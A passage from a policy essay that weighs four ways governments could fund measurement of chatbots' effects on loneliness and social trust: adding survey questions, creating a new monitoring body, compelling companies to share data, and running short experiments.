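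Chatbot conversations are often about people other than the user, and the user's consent doesn't cover them. A woman who asks for advice about her brother's drinking can't consent on his behalf. Data donation tools that sort conversations on her own device would keep such details out of the panel.

### Four ways to spend the money

Adding questions to existing surveys is the cheapest option, and the only one that provides a baseline from before 2022. Some countries are already starting to do this for social outcomes. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO member states recognize social connection as a global health priority*, Thailand plans to include a national happiness scale in its health surveys, and Australia tracks social connection in its well-being framework. In Britain, the survey that asked about chatbots in 2023 also asks about loneliness, so the Office for National Statistics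 could keep asking about both at almost no cost. The objections are that most existing samples are too small to detect plausible effects, and that survey owners have other priorities and little room for new questions. Adding questions can also take years, as it did in Germany's education panel.

A new body could move faster once it existed, and it would be responsible for the whole question. At present, separate institutions measure loneliness, AI use and polarization, and none has to explain how they fit together. But a new body would take years to set up and be easy to abolish. It would also have an incentive to find alarming results, because a monitor that never finds anything may lose its funding. Publishing the thresholds for concern before the data come in would limit that temptation.

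Compelling companies to hand over data would let a monitoring system measure every user's exposure every day at little public expense, which no survey can match. But the records would be of little use for this purpose unless a survey also measured loneliness and trust. Legal disputes could delay access for years. People can also run open models on their own computers, where no company keeps a record, and those with the most private conversations may be the most likely to do so.

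Experiments can show whether a product or feature does harm, which is the question governments most often ask. They are also cheap. With 2,500 people per arm and a correlation of 0.7 between answers before and after, a two-week trial could detect an effect of about 0.06 SD, and paying the abstainers $40 a week would cost $200,000. A government could pay for dozens of such trials with one year of the panel's budget. But short trials would miss effects that take years or fall on non-users, and couldn't show whether the country was becoming lonelier or less trusting.

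Delay would harm some of these options more than others. A trial run next year would give much the same answer as one run this year, except that the models will have changed. Baseline questions lose value each month as more people take up AI or new laws come into force. So a government with little money should first add a few questions on AI use to surveys that already measure trust and loneliness, and open a reporting scheme for serious harms. Trials of specific features should come next, because legislators are regulating those features now. The large panel is worth its price if a government wants to know about slow changes in the whole population and is prepared to pay for ten years. If it would probably stop paying after three, it would learn more by spending the same money on experiments.
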